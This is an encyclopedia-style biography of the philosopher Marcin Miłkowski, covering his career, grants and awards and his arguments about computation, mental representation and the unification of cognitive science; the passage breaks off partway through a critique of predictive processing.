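# Marcin Miłkowski: philosopher of cognitive science and co-developer of LanguageTool

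## Education, posts, grants and editorial work

Marcin Miłkowski is a Polish philosopher of cognitive science who works in Warsaw for the Polish Academy of Sciences, at its Institute of Philosophy and Sociology. His best-known book is *Explaining the Computational Mind* (MIT Press, 2013). He also helped develop LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker.

### Studies, early papers and translations

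Miłkowski entered the University of Warsaw in 1995 through the Collegium MISH, a programme in which humanities students design their own course of study across departments. He studied philosophy, sociology, cultural anthropology and literary theory. He spent 1999–2000 at the Free University of Berlin on an Erasmus scholarship and received his MA in philosophy, summa cum laude, in 2000, according to the May 2026 version of his *Curriculum Vitae*.

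Miłkowski's first publications were mostly on German philosophy. He wrote about Nietzsche's view of Epicurus (1998, in Polish and then in English for the *Journal of Nietzsche Studies*), about Hegel, Nietzsche and conservatism (1999) and, in German, about freedom as ethics in Nietzsche (2001). His subject began to change around 2002, when he published an article on whether Nietzsche could have been right and a chapter on whether any boundary separates cognitive science from the philosophy of mind. He still did some editorial work on German philosophy, co-editing journal issues on Hegel in 2004 and on Marek Siemek, a Warsaw scholar of German idealism, in 2007.

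By then he was well into a doctorate on Daniel Dennett, the American philosopher who held that natural science can fully explain the mind, including consciousness. Jacek Hołówka supervised the thesis, Witold Strawiński and Robert Piłat reviewed it, and the University of Warsaw awarded the degree in 2005. In English Miłkowski gives its title as "Daniel Dennett's naturalized philosophy of mind", where "naturalized" means roughly that philosophy is part of science rather than an authority over it. The longer Polish title is more specific about the argument. *The 2016 Simon Award*, from the International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP), translates it as "Mind Design. Common-sense intuitions vs. naturalism in Daniel Dennett's philosophy of mind". A 2004 article described Dennett's whole philosophy as reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished device does its job.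 Miłkowski was still using the idea in 2013, by then as an account of cognitive science itself.

He was also translating throughout this period, at first mostly computer books. Between 1999 and 2004 he translated into Polish, alone or with a co-translator, manuals on Red Hat Linux, JavaScript, debugging and detecting network intruders, the specification of Microsoft's C# language, and a book about vitamins. He also translated newspaper articles, including pieces by Martha Nussbaum, Richard Sennett and Tony Blair for the daily *Gazeta Wyborcza*.

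The philosophical translations have lasted longer. Miłkowski lists Polish translations of Dennett's essays "True Believers" (2003) and "Real Patterns" (2008) and two of his books, *Sweet Dreams* (2007) and *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), the last with the philosopher Krystyna Bielecka. He also translated *The Analysis of Sensations* by the physicist Ernst Mach (2009) and *The Conscious Mind* by David Chalmers (2010). Chalmers argues that a complete physical account of the brain would still leave consciousness unexplained, a position sharply opposed to Dennett's. Miłkowski taught a Warsaw seminar on Chalmers and his critics in 2010, and in 2013 he published an article whose title calls Chalmers's theory of consciousness "osobliwa" (peculiar). In 2025 he and Bielecka translated her *What is Misrepresentation?* into English.

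### Posts and teaching

The Institute of Philosophy and Sociology of the Polish Academy of Sciences hired Miłkowski in 2005 as an *adiunkt*, roughly an assistant professor, in its Section of Logic and Cognitive Science. Kazimierz Ajdukiewicz founded the section in 1956 as the Section of Logic, and in the 1970s and 1980s its members, under Ryszard Wójcicki, studied the mathematics of logical consequence. The section took its present name in 2002, according to the institute's *Section for Logic and Cognitive Science*.

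In 2011–2012 he was also a specialist in the Linguistic Engineering Group at the Institute of Computer Science of the Polish Academy of Sciences. He worked there on Morfologik, a dictionary that describes the grammar of Polish word forms, as part of the European Union project CESAR. The institute's page *Marcin Miłkowski* lists a related 2012 paper that he wrote with Marcin Woliński and three others about the open dictionary PoliMorf.

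He received his habilitation, the Polish post-doctoral degree that qualifies a scholar for senior academic posts, in 2013. His book *Explaining the Computational Mind* served as the dissertation, and Urszula Żegleń, Tadeusz Szubka, Witold Marciszewski and Jacek Paśniczek reviewed it. The book defends computationalism, the view that cognitive processes are, at least in part, computations. Its defence uses mechanistic explanation, which explains a phenomenon by the parts, activities and organisation that produce it.

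He became an associate professor at the Institute of Philosophy and Sociology in 2014 and chair of the Section in 2020. The Institute still listed him as head of the nine-person Section on 31 May 2026. Prize citations and press reports often call him "Professor", a form of address that goes with his post. This can mislead readers who know the Polish system, where professor is also a state title. The Institute lists him as "Dr hab.", which means he has a habilitation, while his colleagues Jacek Malinowski and Szymon Wróbel hold the higher state title, "Prof. dr hab."

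Miłkowski says he was president of the Institute's foundation from 2016 to 2020 and then its deputy president until 2024, when he moved to its council. He served on the Academy's Committee of Philosophical Sciences as an expert from 2013 to 2019 and as vice-chair from 2020 to 2023, and has been an ordinary member since. He was secretary of the Polish Association for Logic and Philosophy of Science from 2009 to 2015 and sat on its board from 2019 to 2025. He was also financial director of the Center for Philosophical Research, an independent scholarly organisation, from 2006 to 2011.

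He is employed by the Academy but teaches undergraduates at the University of Warsaw, where he has taught logic to psychology students on the English-language programme since 2008. When he wrote his CV, he was also teaching the compulsory introduction to cognitive science (since 2013), the compulsory course in philosophy of mind (since 2014) with an elective sequel (since 2015), and an advanced course with Maciej Haman (since 2019). He also made an online course, "Is the mind a computer?", for Copernicus College.

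### Grants and doctoral students

Two grants from the Polish Ministry of Science funded Miłkowski's work around his habilitation, one for a project on the nature, scope and limits of computational explanation in cognitive science (1380/B/H03/2010/39) and one for a project on models and simulations (0269/H03/2010/70). His later funding came from the National Science Centre, the Polish state agency for basic research. The table lists the grants on which he names himself as principal investigator.

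| Project | Number | Length | Sum (PLN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of Representational Mechanisms | 2011/03/B/HS1/04563 | 2 years | 60,000 |
| Cognitive Science in Search of Unity | 2014/14/E/HS1/00803 | 5 years | about 1.5 million |
| PRELUDIUM BIS 2, for the doctorate of Daniel Piecka | 2020/39/O/HS1/02239 | 4 years | 434,680 |
| Theorizing the Mind: A Cognitive Metascience Approach (OPUS 29) | 2025/57/B/HS1/03084 | 4 years | 1,090,120 |

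The project titles show a change in Miłkowski's interests. The first project was about mental representations, which are states inside a thinking system that are about something and can be accurate or inaccurate, such as a belief about where the keys are. *Cognitive Science in Search of Unity* was about the broader question of how the field's many separate models could fit together. The Copernicus Festival notes in *Marcin Miłkowski* that it was a Sonata Bis grant. That scheme is meant to help researchers set up their own teams. The Institute of Philosophy and Sociology advertised postdoctoral and doctoral places on the project and now describes it in the past tense.

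The newest project takes this work further, into "cognitive metascience", Miłkowski's name for studying scientific theories as tools that scientists think with. The National Science Centre announced the grant on 28 November 2025. In the centre's *Lista wniosków OPUS zakwalifikowanych do finansowania w ramach konkursu OPUS 29* (2025), the application is fifth of the six funded in HS1, the panel that covers philosophy. OPUS is open to researchers at every career stage.

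He has also been the scientific supervisor on seven grants that belonged to younger researchers.

| Researcher | Scheme | Number | Length | Sum (PLN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leon Ciechanowski | Diamond Grant | DI2011008441 | 2 years, extended | not stated |
| Paweł Gładziejewski | FUGA 3 | 2014/12/S/HS1/00343 | 3 years | about 415,000 |
| Witold Wachowski | PRELUDIUM | 2014/15/N/HS1/03994 | 3 years | about 90,000 |
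| Tomasz Korbak | Diamond Grant | DI2015 010945 | 4 years | about 170,000 |
| Błażej Skrzypulec | FUGA 5 | 2016/20/S/HS1/00090 | 3 years | about 440,000 |
| Wiktor Rorot | PRELUDIUM 21 | 2022/45/N/HS1/02434 | 3 years | 176,936 |
| Marcin Rabiza | PRELUDIUM 22 | 2023/49/N/HS1/02461 | 3 years | 201,074 |

The Ministry awarded the Diamond Grants to outstanding students. PRELUDIUM is for people who do not yet have a doctorate, and FUGA funded postdoctoral placements. The six known grant amounts total about 1.49 million PLN, nearly as much as Miłkowski's own largest grant. Gładziejewski and Skrzypulec were once members of the Section, and Rorot is a member now. Rorot's project examines the word "communication" in a large body of papers in biology and cognitive science to find out what researchers mean by it and what purpose it serves in their research.

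Miłkowski has supervised two completed doctorates. Alfredo Vernazzani, whom he advised jointly with Tobias Schlicht, graduated from the Ruhr University Bochum in 2018 with a thesis on whether conscious visual perceptions share a structure with the brain activity that accompanies them. Witold Wachowski graduated from the University of Warsaw in 2020 with a thesis on cognitive systems that extend over several people and their equipment. In May 2026 Miłkowski reported having nine more doctoral students. The Institute of Philosophy and Sociology lists six of them at its Graduate School for Social Research, including Rabiza, who is taking a joint degree with Leiden. In 2020 Miłkowski was also the external examiner for Luke Kersten's Edinburgh thesis, which gives a mechanistic account of computation that extends beyond the head.

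### Awards

Miłkowski received scholarships for young researchers from the Foundation for Polish Science (2002 and 2003), a prize from the weekly *Polityka* (2005) and a three-year ministerial scholarship (2011–2014). He later won three larger philosophy prizes within about two years, two of them for the same book.

In 2014 Miłkowski won the National Science Centre Award, worth 50,000 PLN, for his original version of the computational theory of mind (National Science Centre, 2014). The award goes to researchers under 40 who do basic research in Poland. According to Science in Poland's *National Science Centre Awards presented in Kraków*, it recognises a single achievement rather than a body of work. Each winner also received a steel statuette, which was ball-shaped for the humanities.

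What exactly the jury thought it was rewarding is a little less clear. In its citation the National Science Centre praised the book as an ontological argument, one meant to establish that the mind "is computational in its very essence" and not just that computer models of it are useful. Miłkowski himself gave two descriptions that week. To the Polish Press Agency, whose report Science in Poland carried, he spoke of explaining what it means that the mind is "literally a kind of computer", which fits the citation well enough. In the announcement by the National Science Centre he sounded more like an observer of science: he wanted to understand how researchers who pursue the computational theory actually work, and he had started by describing their practice. (The two reports also disagree about how long the subject had occupied him. One has "for 14 years", the other "since the age of 14".)

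In 2014 Miłkowski also received the Tadeusz Kotarbiński Award for *Explaining the Computational Mind* as the best book in philosophy. Division I of the Polish Academy of Sciences (PAN), which covers the humanities and social sciences, gives the award. The division's current rules list prizes in sixteen fields, with the philosophy prize named after Kotarbiński (PAN 2025). The University of Łódź awards a separate prize with the same name.

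In 2016 he received the Herbert A. Simon Award, which IACAP gives to early-career scholars who look likely to reshape debates between computing and philosophy. He received it for his contribution to the foundations of computational cognitive neuroscience, which models how brains carry out mental tasks. In *2016 IACAP Herbert A. Simon Award*, the association's president, Mariarosaria Taddeo, also cited his work on models of cognition and its mechanisms, so this prize, unlike the other two, was not tied to one book.

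He gave the award lecture in Ferrara that June, on a problem cognitive scientists had recognised since the 1970s. Models of single mental tasks do not automatically combine into a model of a mind. He compared three remedies: building one general architecture and reusing it for every task, writing interfaces that connect separate models, and holding every model to known human limits, such as a working memory of about seven items. He considered the third much weaker than the other two.

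### Editorial work

His longest editorial connection is with *Przegląd Filozoficzno-Literacki* (Philosophical-Literary Review), a Polish quarterly. He edited its issue on the philosophy of mind in 2003, while a doctoral student, and later issues on the philosophy of biology (2011) and on representation in cognitive science (2014). Miłkowski says he was deputy editor-in-chief there from 2011 to 2018, though IACAP called him a managing editor in 2016.

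According to his CV of May 2026, Miłkowski has been an editor of *Paladyn*, a journal of robotics and artificial intelligence, since 2010, and an associate editor of the *European Journal for the Philosophy of Science* since 2017. He also sits on several editorial boards, including those of *Avant* (since 2010), *Zagadnienia Filozoficzne w Nauce* (since 2018), *Science and Engineering Ethics* (since 2021) and the *Journal of Neurophilosophy* (since 2022). He was on the board of *Philosophies* from 2021 to 2023.

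He has guest-edited special issues of *New Ideas in Psychology* (2016), *Theory & Psychology* (2019), *Synthese* (2021) and *Entropy* (2023), each with one or two colleagues. He and Robert Poczobut edited two books for Polish readers, an anthology on the metaphysics of mind (2008) and a large guide to the philosophy of mind (2012). He also edited a two-volume English–Polish dictionary with Dariusz Jemielniak, published in 2014.

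## How he explains computation and representation in the mind

Cognitive scientists often describe the mind or the brain as computing something. In *Explaining the Computational Mind*, Miłkowski argues that such a description explains something when the brain really contains a mechanism that carries out the computation and researchers have described that mechanism fully enough. Otherwise, the description is just a convenient way to talk. In a 2013 summary on his website, he puts the thesis strongly, saying that computation can explain the mind because the mind "is itself computational".

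*Explaining the Computational Mind* tests this on four pieces of research, which Oron Shagrir (2014) lists in his review. They are Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on the rules of thumb people use to solve problems, David Rumelhart and James McClelland's neural network that learns English past tenses, Chris Eliasmith's models of neural circuits, including the ones rats use to navigate, and Barbara Webb's robots. Most of them look very little like an ordinary digital computer. Miłkowski needed a notion of computation that fits what scientists do, and that is broader than the one philosophers of mind had usually used, which was based on formal proofs and Turing machines (Alan Turing's idealised machines that read and write symbols on a tape).

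### How a rat might compute its way home

A rat that has gone looking for food can head home without retracing its steps. One explanation is that it keeps a running total of its own movements, which is called path integration. If the rat leaves home and runs east at 20 cm per second for three seconds, then north at 10 cm per second for two, it ends up 60 cm east and 20 cm north of home. To get back, it should go 60 cm west and 20 cm south.

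For the rat's brain to compute this in Miłkowski's sense, it must contain a mechanism that produces the result. The causal links between the mechanism's parts must match a mathematical model of the computation, so that signals about velocity drive the signals about position. The mechanism must also have computing as its function. Miłkowski explains the last condition in "The False Dichotomy Between Causal Realization and Semantic Computation", published in *Trends in Contemporary Polish Philosophy of Mind* (edited by Grabarczyk and Misztal, 2017). Following the philosopher Ulrich Krohs, he says that a part has a function if it contributes to what the whole does and is there because it is a part of a certain type. A bolt in a car has a function in this sense, unlike a grain in a rock.

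In Miłkowski's account, a computing mechanism processes information only in a minimal sense. Any physical thing that can vary carries some information, and the signals the mechanism processes need not be about anything.

A full explanation covers at least three levels:

| Level | What it describes | In the rat |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | The mechanism's job in its surroundings | Getting home across open ground |
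| Isolated | The computation, with every variable that matters causally | Velocity signals add up to a position |
| Constitutive | The physical parts, in non-computational terms | Neurons and their connections |

Miłkowski's article for the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Computational Theory of Mind*, explains that these are levels of composition, so the things at one level make up the things at the next. They differ from the levels of the vision scientist David Marr, which are three ways of describing one system, by its task, its algorithm and its hardware.

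He demands this much detail because a program can give the right answers without explaining how the rat gets them. The encyclopedia article illustrates this with President Kennedy's death. An atomic bomb would have been enough to kill him, but that doesn't explain how he actually died.

The levels also show why Miłkowski thinks computation alone does not make a mind. The computation sits at the middle level, so it leaves out what the neurons are made of and how the rat's brain relates to the ground the rat runs on. An explanation of navigation needs both. A simpler reason is that pocket calculators would think if computing were enough for cognition.

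### Rocks, magnets and mousetraps

The best-known objection to any such view is that almost any physical object might count as a computer. Hilary Putnam argued that any open physical system implements any finite automaton, a simple abstract machine with a limited number of states. For example, a machine might pass through states A, B and A again. We can label a rock's physical condition in three successive seconds 1, 2 and 3. If we define "A" as "condition 1 or condition 3" and "B" as "condition 2", the rock has also gone through A, B, A. John Searle made a similar argument about a wall. If they are right, calling the brain a computer is true but uninformative.

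Miłkowski replies that scientists can't choose the mapping freely. They must first identify a mechanism's parts and states in physical terms, and those states must cause one another in the way the computation requires. "Condition 1 or condition 3" is a label someone made up afterwards, and it causes nothing. Other philosophers had answered Putnam by asking whether the mapping would still hold if the rock had been a little warmer. Miłkowski thinks this test is too weak, because anyone who can predict what the warmer rock would do can invent a new mapping for it. In *Objections to Computationalism* (2018), he also asks why anyone would buy a new computer if they could ascribe new software to the old one.

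This works against Putnam's trick, but it assumes that science can legitimately appeal to causes and mechanisms, as the encyclopedia article acknowledges. Few cognitive scientists would object to that assumption.

Shagrir raises a harder problem. He favours a semantic account, on which a system computes partly because its states mean something. He points out that the equations for the particles in a magnet can look much like Eliasmith's equations for a rat's neurons, yet nobody says that the magnet computes its temperature. Shagrir can say that the rat's brain carries information about its environment and that the magnet's particles don't carry information of that kind, but this answer isn't open to Miłkowski, because his notion of information has nothing to do with meaning.

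His condition about function rules out the magnet, since nothing put its particles there to do a job. It doesn't so easily rule out a mousetrap, an example from his own book, because somebody chose its parts. Miłkowski says that whether the mousetrap is a computer depends on its role in its environment. Shagrir agrees, but answers that nearly everything has an environment, so Miłkowski still has to say which relations to it matter, without bringing in meaning. Miłkowski could borrow his point about rocks, which is that describing a rock as computing a constant predicts nothing we couldn't already predict from gravity. The same seems true of a mousetrap and its spring. This is a decent answer, but it makes being a computer depend partly on which descriptions we find useful, and he wants it to be an objective matter.

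Shagrir's other complaint is about explanation. He reads Marr as saying that a computational theory should also explain why a particular computation suits the task. The rat's brain adds up velocities, for example, because in the world an animal's velocities over time add up to its change in position. Miłkowski would put this fact at the contextual level, outside the computation. Some of the dispute is about how to classify this fact, but Shagrir also thinks the link to the world distinguishes computational explanations from other explanations that use mathematics.

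He still called the book "a substantial and excellent contribution". Frances Egan reviewed it for the *Review of Metaphysics*, and the publisher's page for *Explaining the Computational Mind* quotes that journal's praise for its "inclusive notion of computation". A Polish review, *Komputacjonizm kontratakuje* (2013) ("Computationalism Strikes Back"), called it an ardent defence of a view that was losing ground to connectionism (the neural-network approach) and neuroscience. That description is slightly odd, because two of Miłkowski's four test cases are a connectionist network and a model from neuroscience.

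### Three objections from his survey

*Objections to Computationalism* reviews more than a dozen objections and finds that none refutes computationalism. It helps that Miłkowski claims only that the brain is an information-processing mechanism and that cognition needs information processing, perhaps along with other things.

Mark Bickhard and Terrence Deacon have argued that a living thing must constantly work to sustain itself, and that this gives it standards of success and failure which a computer lacks. Miłkowski replies that life may well be necessary for cognition too. The objection would count against his view only if being alive ruled out computing, and "people really can compute and perform mathematical proofs without dying." He also notes that a burning candle maintains itself in much the same physical sense. His reply succeeds, at least for the modest claim.

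He is less convincing about the ecological psychologists, who follow James Gibson in holding that animals pick up information from their surroundings without processing it. Miłkowski answers that an animal has to change its state in response to information to pick it up, and that this counts as processing. But he admits that, on his broad definition, all physical causation involves information processing. A Gibsonian could accept that without changing their view. The two sides disagree about whether animals have mechanisms with the function of computing, which a broad definition of information can't settle.

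In an earlier conference version of the survey, Miłkowski considered common sense the most important objection to computationalism, and a successful one, because nobody had given a machine ordinary human common sense. By 2018 he called it a red herring, because the mind could be computational even if nobody ever built such a machine. The logic is fine, but he also says that a computationalist must still show that computation can explain human common sense, so the objection does point to unfinished work. He ends the survey by suggesting that people who stick to most of these criticisms are probably being ideological, which seems unfair to the Gibsonians at least.

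### The gate that computes both AND and OR

Even if a device does compute, its physical workings may leave open what it computes. Nir Fresco and Miłkowski discuss a small electrical device with two inputs and one output, where "low" means 0.1 to 0.5 volts and "high" means 0.6 to 1.0 volts. The last two columns show what the device computes when high voltage stands for 1 (true), and then when low voltage does.

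| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high = 1 | If low = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

In the fourth column, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is AND. In the fifth, it is 1 when at least one input is 1, which is OR, though the device is the same. Twelve of the sixteen possible two-input gates have this ambiguity. The other four just copy or reverse one of their inputs.

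Defenders of semantic accounts conclude that only meaning can determine what the device computes. Joe Dewhurst, in *Individuation Without Representation*, identified computations by physical structure instead. He accepted that, taken to the extreme, this might mean that no two devices ever perform the same computation, since no two are physically identical. Fresco and Miłkowski, in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, think he conceded too much. A gate whose low range starts at 0.11 volts surely does the same thing as one whose low range starts at 0.10, and so might a gate that runs on water.

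They propose that two systems perform the same computation if they use the same number of distinct signals ("digits"), have the same number of processing units and preserve the same relations between inputs and outputs. The parts need not be interchangeable. For example, the IBM 709 used vacuum tubes and the IBM 7090 used transistors, but their circuit logic diagrams were the same.

Fresco and Miłkowski accept that the gate alone may not determine whether it computes AND or OR. Its pattern of high and low signals is fixed, but which logical function that pattern serves depends on how the larger system uses it.

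A critic can object that whether a water gate and an electrical gate perform the same computation depends on how pressure is converted to voltage. Suppose the water gate's output is high pressure only when both inputs are high pressure. If a converter turns high pressure into high voltage, the water gate matches the device in the table. If it turns high pressure into low voltage, the water gate matches a different device, one whose output is low only when both inputs are low. Fresco and Miłkowski say that comparing different kinds of hardware takes suitable conversion, but the three criteria don't determine which conversion is right.

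A semantic theorist would add that meaning immediately determines whether the circuit computes AND or OR. In the *False Dichotomy* paper, Miłkowski replies that this doesn't help unless we know how the circuit is used, and that once we know, a mechanist can use the same facts. He does concede a point to Michael Rescorla, who had imagined two societies that run the same program but read its numerals differently. Miłkowski finds a technical fault in the original base-13 example but grants that a base-8 version works. One society would read "100" as a hundred and the other as sixty-four, and the machine's inner workings would not determine which reading was right.

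The semantic view also has a drawback, as Colombo (2026) explains in *Computational Theory of Mind*. If only systems with representations can compute, and the brain turns out to have no neural representations, then it does not compute. Fresco has since looked for a middle position. In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024) say that the mechanistic approach has shortcomings, and they identify a computation by the system's most immediate function, without appealing to representation.

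### Maps in the head

Computers can work on symbols that mean nothing to them. Searle illustrated this with an imagined person who understands no Chinese but answers questions in it by following English instructions. In his survey, Miłkowski accepts that meaning may require something beyond computation, and much of his later work is about what that could be.

His main candidate is structural similarity, the way a map resembles a place because relations between points on the map match relations between locations. Rats seem to have map-like representations of this kind. In the *False Dichotomy* paper, Miłkowski discusses an experiment by Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster, who recorded up to 250 place cells (neurons that are active when a rat is in particular locations) while rats foraged in an open arena. The rats' home location changed each day. Before a rat set off, the cells fired in brief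 bursts that traced a path from its location to home, and the rat then tended to take a similar path.

A simple detector, such as a cell that fires whenever the rat is at home, could not guide the rat while home is still out of reach, as a map can. Paweł Gładziejewski and Miłkowski defended this distinction in *Structural representations: causally relevant and different from detectors* (2017). They also argued that the map's similarity to what it represents itself affects what the animal does. Roughly, scrambling the rat's map while leaving everything else alone should make the rat get lost more often. Pfeiffer and Foster recorded the cells without scrambling the map, so their result fits the claim but doesn't test it directly.

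According to Artiga (2026), the idea appeals to people who believe in mental representation because it could justify some of the talk of representation in cognitive science without counting every cell that responds to something as a representation.

A map can also be wrong, and Miłkowski thinks a system with real representations must be able to detect such errors. He developed this point with Krystyna Bielecka in *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms* (2020). The rat can't compare its map with the arena directly, but it can compare two sources of information. Suppose path integration puts home 60 cm to the west while a landmark on the wall indicates 80 cm. The rat's brain can detect an error from the mismatch and adjust. On this view, truth and error make a causal difference inside the animal, which many philosophers doubt is possible. In a 2024 paper, Bielecka and Miłkowski added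 that creatures could not learn from their mistakes unless they sometimes misrepresented things.

The weakness is that two sources can agree and both be wrong. If someone had moved the landmark by just the right amount, the rat would notice nothing. Checking for consistency explains how an animal can find errors, but not what makes the map right or wrong.

### Correspondence as information

In *Correspondence Theory of Semantic Information*, Miłkowski (2020) bases semantic information, the kind that can be true or accurate, on structural similarity rather than on correlation, causation or laws of nature. His example is a Canaletto painting of Warsaw's Castle Square, which was detailed enough to help people rebuild the destroyed buildings.

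The formal part comes from the logicians Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman. They start with classifications, which sort particular things (tokens) into types. Let A be the rat's map, with neural patterns as tokens, and let B be the arena, with spots on the floor as tokens. One function, f∧, takes each type on the map to a type in the arena, for example "next to the Home pattern" to "next to home". Another, f∨, takes each spot b in the arena to its pattern on the map. The two classifications stand in an *infomorphism* if, for every spot b and every map type a:

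f∨(b) is of type a if and only if b is of type f∧(a).

In other words, the map places a spot next to home exactly when that spot really is next to home. Real maps are rarely this accurate, so Miłkowski relaxes the condition. He lets things belong to a type to a greater or lesser degree, and he requires the match to hold only for at least some tokens and types. He calls this weaker match an *infocorrespondence*. A map that places nine spots correctly and a tenth incorrectly still meets the relaxed condition.

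In *Correspondence Is Information*, a short piece for the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, Miłkowski considers the objection that matches like that of a map that gets one spot right by luck are far too common. He replies that this is a strength, and that one picture can carry both an obvious message and a hidden one. He says the match is no longer arbitrary once we have settled which classifications we are using. That seems right, but it means that the account depends mostly on whatever settles the classifications. For a rat, that has to be something about how its brain uses the map, and Miłkowski left use for another occasion.

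In *Meaning from matching*, Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) say that a representational mechanism has to refer to something, identify some of its characteristics and evaluate its information about that thing, in order to change what the animal is ready to do. Their new idea is that the brain uses many correspondences at once. For example, path integration and landmarks each give a rat a way of classifying the same floor, and its brain can check one against the other. This idea connects the work on error detection with the theory of correspondence, which had been rather separate.

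Mamak and Miłkowski connect this to representational similarity analysis, a common method in neuroscience. Researchers measure how similar the brain's responses to each pair of things are, then compare the resulting pattern with another, such as how similar the things themselves are. Mamak and Miłkowski interpret a good match as evidence of a network of correspondences. But the brain might never use a match that researchers find, and Mamak and Miłkowski accept that the method alone can't fully describe a representational mechanism.

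*Interactivism mechanized* (2025) draws on Bickhard, whose views on life Miłkowski had dismissed in the survey. Bickhard thinks that representation grows out of an organism's interactions with its environment and that the organism must be able to detect its own errors. He rejects "encodingism", the idea that mental representations are codes standing for things. Miłkowski keeps all of this and adds mechanisms, computation and correspondence. Rejecting encodingism is compatible with the defence of talk of encoding in neuroscience in *Correspondence Is Information* if a code in a rat's brain can carry information about home without yet representing home to the rat. For the code to represent home, the rat has to use it to get there and be able to find out when it has gone wrong.

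## Joint work on how theories of the mind should be built and judged

Cognitive scientists have many models of particular abilities but no theory that they all accept. One group may model how people recognise words and another how they remember lists, using largely unrelated assumptions. Allen Newell was already complaining about this in 1973. Miłkowski worked on the problem in *Cognitive Science in Search of Unity*, a project with a team of philosophers, cognitive psychologists and clinical psychologists. According to the project's page at his institute, IFiS PAN, the team thought that this diversity could help research. They expected that scientists could fit different models together by describing mechanisms, but that a unified theory would be harder to achieve.

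### Integration and unification

Three groups might study how a rat finds its way home, one modelling how it adds up its movements (path integration), another how it recognises landmarks, and a third how its place cells fire. Each model limits what the others can be like. For example, if recordings show that place cells need a tenth of a second to update, a model of path integration that needs faster updates must be wrong. For Miłkowski, integrating the three models means finding the most coherent model that fits within all these limits.

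The integrated model might still be like a Rube Goldberg machine, with many odd parts that explain only how a rat gets home. A unified theory would use a few general principles to explain this and much more, such as how the rat remembers where it ate and how people find their way around a city.

Philosophers who favour mechanistic explanation had mostly studied integration. In 2016 Miłkowski argued that they need not insist on unification, which could be premature in a field with several conflicting models. By 2019, however, he and Przemysław Nowakowski were arguing that although a model of one mechanism can do without unity, anyone who wants a theory of a whole range of phenomena has to aim for it.

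His account of integration has critics too. Taylor (2019), in *Two kinds of explanatory integration in cognitive science*, counts him among the philosophers who think that combining mechanistic explanations with other kinds doesn't produce a genuine explanation. The other kinds include psychological explanations and "dynamicist" ones, which describe how a system changes over time. Taylor challenges this view by comparing the theoretical virtues of the two sorts of combination, which is fair because Miłkowski also judges explanations by their virtues.

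*Integration Without Integrated Models* raises the more practical problem that models often simplify in incompatible ways. For example, one model might treat a neuron as an on-off switch and another as varying smoothly, and no single model can do both. Scientists can still integrate their knowledge by working out which conclusions from the two models are compatible. Miłkowski could answer that a deliberate simplification isn't a fact about the mechanism, so the integrated model needn't preserve it. But then someone has to decide which parts of each model are simplifications, which is often the hard part.

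The project also produced two special journal issues. Miłkowski edited the *Synthese* issue with Mateusz Hohol of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, and the *Theory & Psychology* issue, on mechanisms in psychology, with Hohol and Nowakowski. In *Explanations in Cognitive Science* (2021), their introduction to the *Synthese* issue, Miłkowski and Hohol ask whether the field needs a grand theory, many separate explanations or local integration. According to IFiS PAN's *Special Issues of Theory & Psychology and Synthese*, they also argue that unification today doesn't have to mean reducing one science to another.

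### Four measures of unity, and embodied cognition

Miłkowski and Nowakowski wanted a way to tell how unified a body of research is. They call their subject "representational" unification because it concerns scientists' descriptions of mechanisms rather than nature itself, which may be untidy. They propose four measures on which a set of explanations can do better or worse.

| Measure | What it requires | Example of a failure |
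|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | No needlessly complex or repeated parts | One account of how abstract phrases get their meaning and an unrelated one for concrete phrases |
| Generality and scope | Covering many phenomena | A model of one person doing one task in one session |
| Non-monstrosity | Parts that stand or fall together, so that the same evidence could count against all of them | A list of independent claims about memory, vision and speech |
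| Systematization | Explaining the whole range of phenomena completely and in a uniform way, and showing how they are related | A set of explanations with gaps and no common order |

They applied these measures to embodied cognition, a family of approaches that give the body a larger role in thinking than traditional cognitive science did. Some of its supporters study how bodily experience shapes metaphors, and others build robots whose bodies help control their movement. The psychologist Arthur Glenberg has proposed it as a way to unify most of psychology.

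Miłkowski and Nowakowski call embodied cognition a research tradition, Larry Laudan's term for a long-lived group of theories that share some commitments but can disagree about a lot. For example, Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard think the shape of the body is crucial to cognition, while Alvin Goldman thinks it is irrelevant and focuses on how the brain represents the body.

They conclude that embodied cognition unifies research, but only locally. Newell had wanted a single model to explain a vast range of abilities. Researchers can also achieve some unity across many publications if they keep following the same successful examples. Metaphor researchers, for instance, regularly look for explanations in bodily experience, so their papers have a good deal in common even though nobody has written a single overarching theory.

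This doesn't support Glenberg's larger claim. In 2016 Stephen Goldinger and colleagues listed nine phenomena that embodied cognition doesn't explain, including why people recognise common words faster than rare ones. Miłkowski and Nowakowski agree that embodied cognition has made no progress on word recognition of this kind, and they doubt that it can explain several of the memory effects on the list. But they say this is a problem only for those who, like Glenberg, want embodied cognition to cover nearly everything.

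That seems fair, but it also lets defenders narrow what embodied cognition is supposed to explain whenever it fails somewhere. Laudan's test of progress limits this a little, because a tradition has to keep solving more of the problems it accepts. Some of the successes that Miłkowski and Nowakowski cite have not held up well. In one study, people who had held a hot cup judged another person to be warmer, but larger replications did not find this effect.

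### The case against predictive processing

Predictive processing is a more ambitious candidate for a unified theory. Its supporters hold that the brain works mainly by predicting its input, and they want to explain perception, action and thought in this way. In the standard version, each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below and gets back only the errors. The brain then reduces the errors by changing its predictions or by acting to make them come true. If you reach for a cup in the dark and touch the bare table, you can change your mind about where the cup is or move your hand until you find it.

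Miłkowski criticised the theory with Piotr Litwin, a psychologist at the University of Warsaw. The first two steps below come from their 2020 paper, *Unification by Fiat*, and the rest from a second paper in 2022.

1. A unifying theory should give general, simple, homogeneous and systematic explanations. (These are nearly the same four measures, with "homogeneous" in place of "non-monstrous".)
2. Predictive processing has only loose connections to its own mathematics and to the biology it supposedly describes, so its basic principles are unclear.
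3. It comes in two versions. The general version doesn't give enough detail to test. The hierarchical version, with its levels exchanging predictions and errors, does limit how a brain could work.
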